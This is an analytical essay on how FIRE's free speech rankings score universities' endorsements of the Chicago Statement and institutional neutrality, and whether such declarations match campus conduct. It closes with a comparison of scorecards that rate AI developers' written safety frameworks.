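In the 2027 edition, the University of Texas at Austin scored 60.30 and ranked 124th, while Texas Tech scored 57.30 and ranked 193rd, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Universities Earn F Rating on Free Speech*. The two universities were 69 places apart with a difference of only 3 points, the value of one endorsement.

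The table below uses published scores to estimate where each school would rank if it gained or lost endorsement points and all other schools' scores stayed the same. The Chicago score comes from JNS's *University of Chicago tops FIRE free-speech ranking, NYU comes in last*, the Harvard score from The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Is No Longer Last in FIRE’s Free Speech Rankings* and the Williams score from Why Evolution Is True's *FIRE’s new rankings of American universities and colleges* (2025). The others come from FIRE, Hinnefeld and the Kenyon Collegian.

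| School and edition | Published score and rank | Change | Estimated new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2027 | 81, 1st | −6 | 7th to 23rd |
| DePauw, 2027 | 72, 25th | −3 | 25th to 46th |
| Yale, 2026 | 62.5, 58th | −3 | About 91st |
| Kenyon, 2027 | 63.6, 76th | −3 | About 120th |
| Harvard, 2026 | 49.7, 245th | −3 | 245th to 254th |
| Indiana, 2027 | 51, 256th | −3 | 256th to 260th |
| Tennessee, 2027 | 66.8, 47th | +6 | About 24th |
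| Williams, 2026 | 56, 166th | +6 | 60th to 70th |

Kenyon would lose about 44 places and Williams would gain about 100, while Indiana would lose at most four. Chicago would lose first place. The estimates would be smaller if FIRE removed the points from every school at once, because many of an adopter's rivals would also lose points.

Changing the written rules as well has a much larger effect. Williams has a yellow light, and a green one would add 10 points to the 6 from endorsements. With the same student answers, its 2026 score would then have been about 72, just outside the top ten.

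MIT Free Speech Alliance's *College Free Speech Rankings* reports a similar result for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ranked 82nd that year. The group calculated that MIT would have ranked 10th with institutional neutrality and a green light rating for its written policies, both of which the group campaigns for. Under FIRE's scoring, the neutrality statement would have added 3 points and the green light rating 10.

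The distinction between endorsements and written policies matters to anyone who objects to rewarding universities for documents. Repealing a vague speech code removes a rule that officials could use to punish someone, while an endorsement may leave every rule in place. If FIRE stopped counting endorsements but kept rating written policies, documents would still have most of their current influence on the ranking.

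### Do the surveys dominate?

Michael Roth, the president of Wesleyan University, supports FIRE financially but objects to the endorsement points. In The Wesleyan Argus article *FIRE Updates the University’s Grade in Most Recent Report* (2026), he called the Chicago Statement "a branding exercise for the University of Chicago" and said that awarding points for adopting it is unworthy of FIRE.

Students' answers seem to matter far more than endorsements and written policies. The Kenyon Collegian concluded as much from Kenyon's score, and Stevens told JNS that an A is probably hard to reach because the student survey makes up so much of the total. He said a perfect score would require perfect answers from every student.

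His remark also shows why the ranges in the formula exaggerate how much the survey affects the order of schools. Students at the same school never all give the best answers or all give the worst, so school averages stay well inside the possible range. Scores for documents do reach the extremes, because a school receives either all of the points for an endorsement or none.

In 2027, Chicago ranked first with 81 points. It got 11 of them from having both endorsements and a green light, and the other 70 from the survey and controversies. Indiana, which ranked 256th, had the Chicago Statement and yellow ratings for some of its rules. If its overall rating was also yellow, its documents lowered its score by a net 2 points, and the survey and controversies gave it 53. Documents would then account for 13 of the 30 points between the two schools, and the survey and controversies for the other 17.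 Two schools cannot represent all 261, but the survey's 84-point range does not give it four-fifths of the influence on rank.

The endorsements alone have a smaller effect, though still more than their 6 points out of 105, or 6%, suggest. The published 2027 scores imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for the overall score. FIRE's adoption lists would give the exact spread of the endorsement points. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of schools had each endorsement, and that the two endorsements were unrelated to each other and to the rest of the score. Together they would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 5.8 for everything else. Their effective weight would then be 1.7/(1.7 + 5.8), or about 23%.

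In the earlier example of a decent conduct measure and a weakly informative declaration, a rater could give the declaration up to 32% of the weight before it harmed the rating. A weight of 23% would be within that limit if FIRE's other components tracked conduct as well as the measure in that example. But most of them measure perceptions, so it is unclear how accurately they track conduct.

Surveys therefore dominate the level of the scores, but the claim that they also dominate the order is too strong. Roth's objection is strongest in the middle of the table, where one endorsement can outweigh a real difference between two campuses, and has little force at the bottom.

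Documents also cannot explain every large move. The University of California, Davis was among the bottom ten schools in 2026, and FIRE's *2027 Rankings* puts it 24th with a score of 73, the biggest rise in the country. Its score must have risen by at least 22 points, which is more than the full range of the document components.

### Yale and Harvard

Yale rose from 155th to 58th in the 2026 edition of FIRE's free speech rankings, the first edition to count endorsements. Its published score rose by more than 18 points, from 44.04 (FIRE, 2024) to 62.46 (FIRE, 2026), but the two editions used different methods. After recalculating the earlier score, FIRE put the gain at 6 points, so about 12 of the 18 points came from the change of scale.

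Half of the remaining gain, 3 points, came from a declaration of institutional neutrality. Yale adopted neutrality in October 2024 on the advice of a committee that its new president, Maurie McInnis, had appointed a month earlier, according to The Buckley Beacon's *Yale Improves Its FIRE Ranking By 97 Spots* (2025). Stevens wrote only that the jump "coincided with" the decision, and FIRE also credited students' answers.

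*FIRE's 2026 Free Speech Rankings*, from the Buckley Institute, reports that Yale ranked third for tolerance of controversial speakers and rose from 95th to 20th for students' comfort in expressing ideas. The institute, which promotes intellectual diversity at Yale, claims some of the credit, but the survey results do not depend on that claim.

Without the neutrality points, Yale would have scored 59.46 and received an F instead of a D-minus, because FIRE gives an F to any score that rounds to less than 60. Of the 257 schools, 166 received an F, and Yale would have been at the top of that group, in about 91st place.

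Neutrality explains half of Yale's rise in points, which is a less misleading measure than its share of the 97 places Yale gained. Yale's recalculated earlier score, about 56.5, would have ranked somewhere in the 150s. The first 3 points above that were worth about 64 places and the next 3 about 33, because more schools have scores in the lower range. Neutrality therefore explains a third of the rise in rank if its 3 points are counted last and two-thirds if they are counted first.

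Ranks published before 2026 raise another problem, because FIRE calculated them without endorsement points. Georgetown University also rose more than 100 places in the 2026 edition, though it still received an F. According to The Hoya's *Georgetown rises over 100 spots in free speech rankings, maintains F grade*, the university had adopted the Chicago Statement in 2017. Part of its rise may have come from new credit for an eight-year-old decision.

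The change of scale affected Harvard's score even more. The Harvard Crimson reports that FIRE ranked the university last in both 2023 and 2024, with a score of 0.00, and 245th in 2025, with a score of 49.74. Under the old method, zero was five standard deviations below the average school, before any adjustment for written rules. The new scale has an average of around 60 and a standard deviation of about 6, so the same position would be near 30.

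By that rough conversion, about 30 of Harvard's 50 extra points came from the new scale and 20 from changes in the components of its score. The conversion turns Yale's old score into 56.4, close to FIRE's own recalculation. The conversion is less reliable for Harvard, because two scores of exactly zero suggest that FIRE set zero as the minimum. If so, Harvard's true starting score was lower and its real improvement larger.

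FIRE cited Harvard's neutrality statement, which was worth at most 3 points. Without those points, Harvard's result would still have been poor, but it would have finished above Indiana, which ranked 255th with a score of 44. The statement therefore accounts for at most nine of the 12 places between Harvard and last.

Harvard then rose to 74th in the 2027 edition, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The University of Chicago tops FIRE's new free-speech rankings* (2026). Schools near that rank scored about 64, so Harvard gained about 14 points in a year. The change of scale and the neutrality points can't explain this second rise, because Harvard's 2026 score already included both. A better rating for its written rules, fading penalties, or better survey results could each explain some of it.

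### Indiana and Texas A&M

Indiana's score rose from 44 to 51 in the 2027 edition. Adopting the Chicago Statement added 3 of those 7 points and, as the table shows, improved its rank by at most four places. The university still slipped from 255th to 256th because FIRE ranked four more schools and many others also improved.

Some of the other 4 points may have come from older penalties shrinking. FIRE cites Indiana for six controversies, all from 2024 and 2025, and reduces each outstanding penalty by a point a year. FIRE's *The University of Chicago* reports that Chicago's score rose 5 points in the 2026 edition as its old penalties diminished. A university can thus raise its score by avoiding new controversies for a few years. The increase is fair if officials have changed how they behave, but misleading if no controversy has tested them.

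A university cannot earn points for neutrality just by calling its policy neutral. FIRE judged Indiana's neutrality policy inadequate and gave it no points. If FIRE had accepted the policy, Indiana would have scored 54 and ranked somewhere in the 230s.

But written policies could still raise Indiana's ranking. If its overall rating is yellow and the 2026 values still apply, a green light and an acceptable neutrality policy would add 13 points. That would bring its score to 64, or about 75th place, even if the administration and students' answers about it stayed the same. FIRE awards the 3 points for the first step without waiting to see how the university handles a controversy, though Stevens was cautious about what that step had shown. "It's good to do that," he told Indiana Public Media, "but when the rubber hits the road in a controversy, we'll see what happens."

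Several recorded incidents can outweigh a university's endorsements. Texas State University fell from 112th to 259th in the 2027 edition after it dismissed a tenured historian over a political speech, expelled a student over comments mocking the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and cancelled a visit by a travelling museum of Black history. At the 2026 rates, those three actions would lower the university's score by 8 to 11 points, depending on how many happened in the previous calendar year. A smaller record can also matter in the middle of the table. The University of Florida dropped from 45th to 119th, and FIRE cited a controversy over a student Republican group, according to News From The States.

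Texas A&M ranked only 192nd, although Texas Policy Research notes that it was the only one of 12 Texas universities with a green light for its written policies. Its score fell by nearly 7 points to 57.37, which FIRE attributed to penalties from several controversies and students' declining confidence in the administration. The University of Texas at El Paso, which had no green light, ranked 48th with 66.81. If the 2026 values still applied, El Paso scored at least 10 points lower than Texas A&M on written policies and more than 19 points higher on the other components combined.

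Texas A&M's good written commitments only partly offset its poor record. With a yellow light rating, it would have scored 47.37, less than Texas State, and would have been among the three lowest-ranked universities in the country.

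## Do universities behave as their declared principles say?

Universities that adopted the Chicago Statement appear near both the top and the bottom of FIRE's ranking. Purdue, which adopted it in 2015, ranked seventh in the 2027 edition, and Hinnefeld reports that FIRE listed no speech controversies there in three years. Columbia adopted it in 2016, according to the Chicago Maroon, and ranked 256th of 257 in the 2026 edition.

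Two universities are too few to show whether adopters behave better on average. There appears to be no sound study comparing adopters of the statement, or of institutional neutrality, with similar universities on punished scholars, cancelled speakers or self-censorship. The weaker evidence available consists of FIRE's comparison of speech codes, its records of controversies, and the recorded conduct of a handful of universities before and after a declaration.

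The closest academic work is a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the heckler's veto* (Lucas, 2025), which analysed answers from 55,102 undergraduates in FIRE's 2023 survey. Of these students, 27% would consider violence to suppress speech they disagreed with. Those who said it was extremely clear that their administrators protected free speech were significantly less likely to consider it. Lucas recommended that universities adopt both the Chicago Statement and neutrality, but he grouped students by how they saw their administrators, not by whether their university had declared any principles. His recommendation therefore depends on the assumption that adoption makes an administration's support for free speech clearer to students.

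A better study would record when each university adopted a statement and which body voted for it. It would then track cancellations and punishments for several years before and after that date, both at adopters and at similar universities that never adopted a statement. Even then, a modest effect would be hard to detect. If a fifth of FIRE's 261 schools were adopters and a fifth of all schools cancelled at least one event during the study, the two groups' cancellation rates would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

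### FIRE's case that adoption helps

Sceptics often ask FIRE what adopters of the Chicago Statement have improved. FIRE's *Five years of the ‘Chicago Statement’* claims benefits in two areas, speech codes and administrators' behaviour, and calls its observations anecdotal.

FIRE compared 79 adopters with the 478 colleges whose written speech codes it rated for 2021. It reported that 12.7% of adopters had a green light, against 11.7% of all rated colleges, and that 10.1% had a red light, against 21.3%. The right base for the adopters' percentages is the 47 that had their own rating, because 17 of the 79 had no rating and another 15 were university systems, whose campuses FIRE rates one by one. Using all 79 understates the difference in green lights and overstates the difference in red lights.

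| Rating of written rules | All 478 rated colleges | Adopters, as a share of all 79 | Adopters, as a share of the 47 with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 11.7% | 12.7% | 21% |
| Yellow | 65.3% | 36.7% | 62% |
| Red | 21.3% | 10.1% | 17% |

On the corrected base, adopters were nearly twice as likely as rated colleges in general to have a green light, but only slightly less likely to have a red one. Ten green lights among 47 colleges is a borderline result, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The gap in red lights could easily be due to chance. FIRE warned that the two samples were not alike, and that faculty bodies rather than administrations had made many of the adoptions.

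A snapshot also cannot show whether the statement or the good rules came first. Adopters may have rewritten their rules, or universities that already had good rules may have signed. FIRE counted 5 universities with both a statement and good rules in its 2019 report and 15 in its 2021 report. When FIRE first remarked on the trend, it said that more green light institutions were endorsing statements of principle, which fits the second explanation.

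FIRE's best example of rules improving after adoption of the Chicago Statement is the University of Maine. The trustees of its system adopted the statement in 2017. Two years later, FIRE named the university's policy on free speech and assembly its "Speech Code of the Month", a title it gives to rules it considers bad. The university then worked with FIRE to revise the policy, adding language from the system's statement, and FIRE gave the new version a green light. But the statement had not led anyone to change the policy in the two years after its adoption, and the revision came after outside pressure. FIRE concedes that it can seldom pinpoint why a university revises a policy.

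FIRE describes several universities whose administrators resisted demands for punishment. In the summer of 2020, a Kansas State University student mocked George Floyd in a tweet, a month after police killed Floyd in Minneapolis. The university's president immediately faced calls to discipline the student and a petition to ban the student's group. FIRE wrote to remind the president of the First Amendment and of the university's own statement on free expression. The university declined to punish the student, explaining that "we cannot violate the law".

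That reason weakens the example, because Kansas State is a public university and the First Amendment would have protected the student even if the university had never endorsed anything. FIRE's example from the University of Chicago fits its argument better, because Chicago is private. Chicago's president, Robert Zimmer, cited the Chicago Principles by name when he refused to discipline a professor who had criticised diversity initiatives. But Chicago wrote the principles to describe its own habits, so the episode is weak evidence about universities that borrowed them.

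FIRE concludes that Chicago Statement schools "consistently rise to the challenge". Its examples cannot support "consistently", because FIRE chose successes and did not count failures. American University, which adopted the statement, belongs in a count of failures. *Promising the First Amendment* (Schanzenbach and Yuracko, 2024) cites student press reports that in January 2024 the university banned protests inside its buildings and threatened discipline over posters that did not promote inclusivity. The ban on indoor protest may be a permissible rule about place, but the poster rule restricts posters by their content, which is harder to reconcile with the statement.

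### False assurances

Sigal Ben-Porath, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in "Against Endorsing the Chicago Principles" that universities should not adopt the Chicago Principles. FIRE's *A response to 'Against Endorsing the Chicago Principles'* quotes her charge that the principles offer "false assurances" and have "limited value". She called them a "blunt tool" whose legalistic framework cannot resolve the tensions of a modern campus. She argued that they give little guidance when students oppose a speaker whom a professor has invited, or when minority students believe that ordinary practices at their college undermine their equal membership. She also objected that endorsing the principles disadvantages people who bear an unequal burden when free speech protects biased views.

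FIRE replied that nobody expects a statement to solve every problem. It argued that an endorsement gives administrators guidance before a controversy starts and lets students and staff hold the university to its promise. It added that colleges find non-discrimination statements worthwhile even though these don't end racism, and that the First Amendment is blunter than the Chicago Statement yet plainly effective. FIRE answered the objection about unequal burden by saying that restrictions on speech have often fallen on marginalised groups. It listed left-wing professors and students it had defended, including a student detained for handing out flyers that read "Shut Down Capitalism".

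The comparison with the First Amendment is the weakest part of the reply, because judges enforce the First Amendment against public universities, while a university that adopts the Chicago Statement usually judges its own compliance. The argument about accountability is better. At Kansas State, for example, FIRE's letter to the president quoted the university's own promise. But this kind of accountability requires somebody to be watching, which is more likely at universities that attract national attention.

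Evidence could settle part of Ben-Porath's charge, since a declaration gives false assurance only if people expect protection because of it and then do not receive it. Columbia's students do not seem to have been falsely assured. In the 2025 edition, eight years after the university adopted the principles, their ratings placed its administration 247th of 251 for support of free speech. An applicant who has never visited the campus is more likely to take an endorsement at face value, and so is a rater who awards points for it.

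Ben-Porath and FIRE agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Ben-Porath urged universities to treat endorsement as the start of a conversation about campus speech rather than an end in itself, and FIRE replied that it hoped for exactly that.

### What FIRE's rankings can show

Comparing adopters' overall scores with other schools' would be circular in the 2026 and 2027 editions, because an endorsement adds 3 points to the score. FIRE's longer record is somewhat more useful. Stevens names ten universities that have consistently done better than most of their peers since 2020. Six of them (Claremont McKenna, Purdue, Colorado Boulder, Florida State, George Mason and Kansas State) were on FIRE's 2021 list of adopters with a green light, and a seventh is Chicago itself. Even if a third of all ranked schools were adopters, ten schools drawn at random would include seven or more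 adopters only about 2% of the time.

So adopters are probably overrepresented among the steady high performers. But those six also had good written rules, which have long earned points in FIRE's scores, and the list doesn't let us separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of the rules. Endorsement points may also have entered the long-run comparison through FIRE's recalculated scores.

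In April 2015, Princeton became the first university to follow Chicago, but it received an F in the 2026 edition. UCLA also received an F, despite a green light for its written rules. Barnard College came last.

Ranks also change a lot while declarations stay the same. FIRE's *Shake-up at the top* reported that Chicago, Claremont McKenna and Purdue had dropped out of the top ten in the 2024 edition, though none had renounced its commitments. Vanderbilt endorsed the Chicago Statement in 2016 and was one of only two ranked schools to hold both commitments before 2020. It ranked 140th in the 2025 edition, which gave no points for either commitment, and 7th in the next, which gave points for both. Stevens attributes much of the rise to those old commitments and to Vanderbilt fixing its one "yellow light" policy, though more of its students also said they could discuss difficult topics openly.

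Two colleges that declared neutrality at about the same time moved in opposite directions. Dartmouth adopted neutrality as a stated principle and also revised its binding rules to earn a green light. The share of its students who found it very or extremely clear that the administration supports free speech rose from 20% to 27%. That is an improvement in what students believe, but the share is still below the national figure of 36%.

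Barnard's president announced neutrality on 11 September 2024, according to ACTA's *Adopt a Policy of Institutional Neutrality*. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *Harvard, Columbia rank last in nonprofit's 2025 college free speech scorecard* said that the college had also adopted the Chicago Principles. The following May, Barnard suspended three student journalists after a pro-Palestinian protest in Columbia's library, although they had left before the police went in. It lifted the suspensions a few days later. It had also investigated a student radio journalist over a protest that she had missed because she was in the studio anchoring a broadcast. In FIRE's 2026 rankings, Barnard's score for administrative support was the lowest FIRE had ever recorded. That score may partly reflect students' memories of the previous year's protests, but the suspensions came eight months after Barnard declared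 neutrality.

### Columbia and Purdue

Stevens publishes Columbia's average on each survey component, so readers can calculate how much of its poor 2026 score came from students' answers. Columbia's six averages add up to 58.89 points, only about 3 points below the national total of about 62.1. Its documents and its record in controversies together lowered its score by another 16 points, to an overall 42.89.

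Stevens gives Columbia a yellow light, which lowers its score by 5 points. The other 11 points it lost are its penalties for controversies minus any credit FIRE gave it for endorsements. If FIRE gave it 3 points for the Chicago Statement and none for neutrality, Columbia lost 14 points for controversies.

Purdue scored 76.24 in the same edition. The table is based on the assumptions that Purdue received credit for both endorsements, still held its 2021 green light, and had no bonuses or penalties from controversies.

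| 2026 edition | Purdue | Columbia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student survey | 65.24 | 58.89 | 6.35 |
| Documents | 11 | −2 | 13 |
| Controversies | 0 | −14 | 14 |
| Overall score | 76.24 | 42.89 | 33.35 |

On these assumptions, recorded controversies account for the largest part of the gap, and written rules and neutrality account for most of the rest. Students account for less than a fifth. Columbia's students are unusually tolerant, ranking 7th for their willingness to allow controversial liberal speakers and 15th for controversial conservative ones. But they have little confidence in the administration, ranking second to last on that measure.

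The incidents behind the penalties involve speech from several political viewpoints. Columbia suspended four students for a year and gave them 24 hours to leave university housing after they allegedly hosted an event called "Resistance 101" in a dormitory. A public health professor lost his courses and then his position after a newspaper article accused him of pro-Palestinian indoctrination. The university also investigated a doctoral student, Daniel Di Martino, over social media posts about transgender rights, and officials told him that such posts could create a "hostile environment".

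The Di Martino case is the clearest conflict with the Chicago Statement, which rejects suppressing ideas because others find them offensive. Columbia could answer that the statement allows restrictions on genuine harassment, and that a university that takes federal money must legally act to prevent discrimination. In 2025 the Department of Education was investigating 60 universities over their handling of antisemitic harassment. A university in that position can face penalties both for restricting speech and for failing to restrict it.

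FIRE's count of controversies also includes incidents in which the university violated no commitment. FIRE deducts points when protesters disrupt an event, however the administration responds, and an incident can also earn a university points. Harvard gained points when its interim president, Alan Garber, finished a speech and stressed the importance of free expression after a protester covered him in glitter. Columbia's 11 controversies and Purdue's zero therefore reflect both how often trouble arose and how officials responded.

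Purdue's zero does not reflect a 2025 dispute with *The Exponent*, an independent student newspaper there. In the spring or early summer of that year, the paper announced that it would remove the names and images of pro-Palestinian activists from its website because it feared the federal government would use them. In response, Purdue cited its new neutrality policy, told the paper to stop using "Purdue" in its web address, ended preferential parking for its staff and said it would no longer circulate the paper. Stevens wrote that the incident had come just too late for the 2026 ranking and would affect Purdue's score in 2027.

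Yet Hinnefeld found no controversies listed for Purdue in the 2027 edition, even though FIRE itself had criticised the incident in print. The incident involved an independent newspaper's web address and delivery arrangements, which may not have fitted the categories in FIRE's databases. The omission made little difference to Purdue's score, which Purdue University's *Purdue lands spot among nation's best in 2027 College Free Speech Rankings* gives as 76.9. At the 2026 rates, the heaviest penalty for an action against a student group would have shrunk to 2 points by then.

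Steve Schultz, Purdue's general counsel, told Hinnefeld that disputes over speakers sometimes arise there, and that "when in doubt, we find a way for the expressive activity to occur". If that is accurate, good practice could explain an absence of public controversies, but so could a lack of invitations to controversial speakers.

### Why adopters differ from other universities anyway

Many universities that adopt a statement already differ from those that don't. Vanderbilt's chancellor, Daniel Diermeier, told the Chicago Maroon that the report behind the Chicago Statement "was there to codify existing practice". Geoffrey Stone, who chaired the committee that wrote the report, said the committee was writing about its own university and did not intend for others to adopt the result. If universities that are already tolerant are more likely to adopt the statement, adopters will have better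 records than non-adopters even if the statement changes nothing.

Selection can also work the other way. Indiana adopted the statement after two years of damaging controversies, and Barnard declared neutrality a few months after protests there drew national attention. Universities that sign to repair their reputations start with bad records, which would make adoption look useless or harmful even if it helped. A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters mixes these universities with adopters that already had good records, and the result depends on which group is larger. Good records were probably more common among early adopters and bad ones among recent adopters, so an average from 2020 would not be a safe guide to one from 2026.

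Universities that put more effort into their declarations do not obviously perform better. Mitch Daniels, then Purdue's president, said he had "xeroxed" the Chicago principles when he saw them, according to FIRE. Columbia did far more drafting. In 2018 its senate passed its own resolutions on free expression and academic freedom, which applied First Amendment principles to campus debate, and its current provost, Angela Olinto, sat on the committee that wrote the Chicago Statement. Eli Noam, who co-chairs Columbia's Academic Freedom Council, told the Chicago Maroon that his problem with the principles is that "they're not self-enforcing". Columbia's resolutions were not self-enforcing either, although he considered them better suited to real disputes.

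Noam attributed the difference between Columbia and Chicago to tradition, and Tom Ginsburg, who directs a free expression forum at Chicago, described a commitment there that is 130 years old. This explanation is plausible but easy to invoke after the fact, because Columbia also has a long tradition of protest and argument. Columbia had also ranked last for 2023, before the war in Gaza and the protests that followed (FIRE, 2024). Its rank for students' confidence in the administration then fell from 163rd in an earlier edition to 247th and then 256th. Columbia held the same declaration throughout, so the declaration cannot explain the fall, although it evidently did not prevent it.

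Some adopters had little choice. In 2019, Florida's governor asked the state's public universities to adopt a resolution modelled on the Chicago Statement, and the presidents of all 12 signed one. Florida State then worked with FIRE to earn a green light, but two other universities in the system already had one. Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida university speech ranks above national average, damaged by incidents*, reports that the seven Florida universities in the 2027 ranking averaged a D, against a national average of D-minus. That advantage is small given that every public university in the state had signed, and part of it comes from the 3 points the ranking gives for signing.

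A state that requires universities to adopt a free speech statement may restrict speech in other ways. *America's Censored Campuses 2025* (Reid, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of US college students now study in a state with at least one law or policy limiting what universities may teach or how they may operate. If such a law leads a professor to drop a topic, students may blame the university, making its record look worse than its own choices warrant. A fair comparison would match universities that adopted a statement with universities in the same state that did not, and public universities with public ones. Comparing Purdue with Columbia does neither, because they are in different states and only Purdue is public.

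### Neutrality as a reason to restrict speech

A declaration of neutrality can make conduct worse if officials use it to justify restrictions. Purdue's treatment of *The Exponent* is one case, since neutrality is meant to limit what the university says, not what its student journalists say. Another occurred at the University of Texas at Austin, where, according to FIRE, a Graduate Student Assembly representative introduced two resolutions against carrying out a state law that abolished university diversity programmes. An administrator blocked them on the grounds that a sponsored student organisation could not issue political speech in its official capacity, although the assembly exists to speak for graduate students on campus policy. FIRE and the American Civil Liberties Union of Texas wrote to the university that neutrality did not require blocking the resolutions.

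FIRE's *How schools still abuse 'institutional neutrality' to silence speech* says that colleges regularly claim to embrace neutrality and then suppress speech in its name. This does not show that neutral universities restrict more speech than others, since officials who want to block a resolution can usually cite some other rule. But FIRE's scoring has a gap, because a university keeps its points for neutrality even when it applies the policy to the people the policy was supposed to free.

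PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, worries most about neutrality policies that legislators impose. It accepts that not every neutrality policy leads to censorship, but thinks writing neutrality into state law is likely to, partly because officials must decide which topics count as controversial and what a university's mission is. An administrator who fears breaking the law has reason to read the policy broadly.

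Some universities practise neutrality without declaring it. *Universities Are Practicing Neutrality* (Selterman, 2026) describes the University of Maryland, College Park, which has no neutrality policy but behaves as though it had one. A scorecard based only on declared policies gives Maryland no credit for neutrality, and a researcher who used Maryland as a non-neutral comparison would underestimate any effect of neutrality.

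### Would an enforceable promise work better?

Schanzenbach and Yuracko, two law professors at Northwestern University, propose a firmer kind of declaration. Their working paper is a legal argument and does not test whether universities that adopt such a declaration follow it. They examined the promises that private universities make to students in handbooks and similar documents, using Chicago, Stanford, Pennsylvania, Harvard, Northwestern and MIT as examples. They then asked whether universities can enforce speech codes consistently enough to meet those promises and comply with federal anti-discrimination law.

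They concluded that most universities cannot behave as their declared principles say. Different groups within a university write policies that contradict each other, disciplinary panels work informally and without relying on precedent, and the people who decide cases tend to share a political outlook. As a result, universities treat similar speech unevenly. The problem was visible at congressional hearings in 2023, when the presidents of Harvard, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania struggled to explain why they had punished or condemned some kinds of speech and not others.

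The two authors recommend that private universities commit by contract to follow the First Amendment outside the classroom. Administrators would then have a large body of court decisions to follow, and students who thought the university had broken its promise could go to court. This addresses Noam's complaint about principles that do not enforce themselves. Under Spence's theory of signalling, the contract would also be more credible than a bare endorsement, because a university that expects to punish unpopular speech would have more to lose by making the promise.

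The First Amendment already binds public universities, so their experience offers a rough check on how much legal force achieves. Schanzenbach and Yuracko cite that experience as evidence that the commitment does not bring chaos. It is less clear whether it brings good conduct. Public universities make up six of the top ten in the 2027 edition, as listed by Why Evolution Is True, and four of the bottom ten: Indiana, Rutgers, Texas State and the University of Washington. Texas State dismissed a tenured historian over off-campus speech even though the Constitution limited its power to do so. A court can give a dismissed professor a remedy, but usually long after students and colleagues have decided what is safe to say.

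## What do scorecards of AI developers measure?

FIRE can rate universities partly on recorded disputes over speakers, professors and students. AI developers leave fewer records of their conduct. Most of their safety work happens in private, and raters can't count the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, until one happens. Scorecards of AI developers therefore depend heavily on what the companies publish, but they measure different things. SaferAI scores only the text of safety frameworks. FLI's experts grade documents, test results and incidents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much a company discloses.

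### How SaferAI scores a framework

For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

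A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, and 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can find the sentence in dispute.

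One criterion looks for an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail. Cohere, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. The median score was 0%. The scores depend only on the text of each framework, so they don't measure whether a company actually has such an executive or how much influence that person has.

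The table gives SaferAI's results for six of the 12 companies. The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
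| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The 54% in the last row is the score for a framework combining provisions that companies have already written, which weakens the complaint that SaferAI's standard is unrealistic. But it is still well short of full marks. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept. SaferAI would give credit for a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or even a described scenario, but frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

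The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the standard used. An earlier scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' stated policies with 42 recommended practices, and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI's scorecard gave them 34% and 18%. Both put Anthropic ahead, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different view of how much the two companies had promised, depending on which one it was.

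SaferAI's scores also reflect its view of which risks matter. Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, on the grounds that the methods for studying whether such capabilities will arise and cause harm are immature. Cohere scored no more than 10% on the criterion for justifying exclusions, even though most frameworks give no reasons for theirs. Readers who share Cohere's doubts may give less weight to its last place.

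SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. This is a conflict of interest, and it suggests that a company can raise its score by getting good drafting advice. That would be a real improvement if the company then did what the new text says.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores above apply to earlier versions of the frameworks. For example, SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

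### Why SaferAI ignores everything else

SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, used all the documents companies had published, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues gave three reasons for narrowing the evidence to frameworks. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described a broad search for unknown risks in 2022, but a rater could not tell whether it still carried out such searches. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, so using all published documents could favour them. Third, system cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that raters would struggle to score them consistently.

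This makes the comparison fairer but widens the gap between the score and the company's behaviour. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may be too high for a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them, and too low for one that has good practices but publishes little about them. They mention xAI, which released a model without the system card its framework had led readers to expect. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, cautions that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed".

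SaferAI's criteria also measure whether a framework contains a provision rather than how good the provision is. A company can earn points for defining a capability threshold even if it is set so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, or for promising an outside audit even if the company chooses a weak auditor. A document score can therefore miss both kinds of decoupling, between policy and practice and between practice and results.

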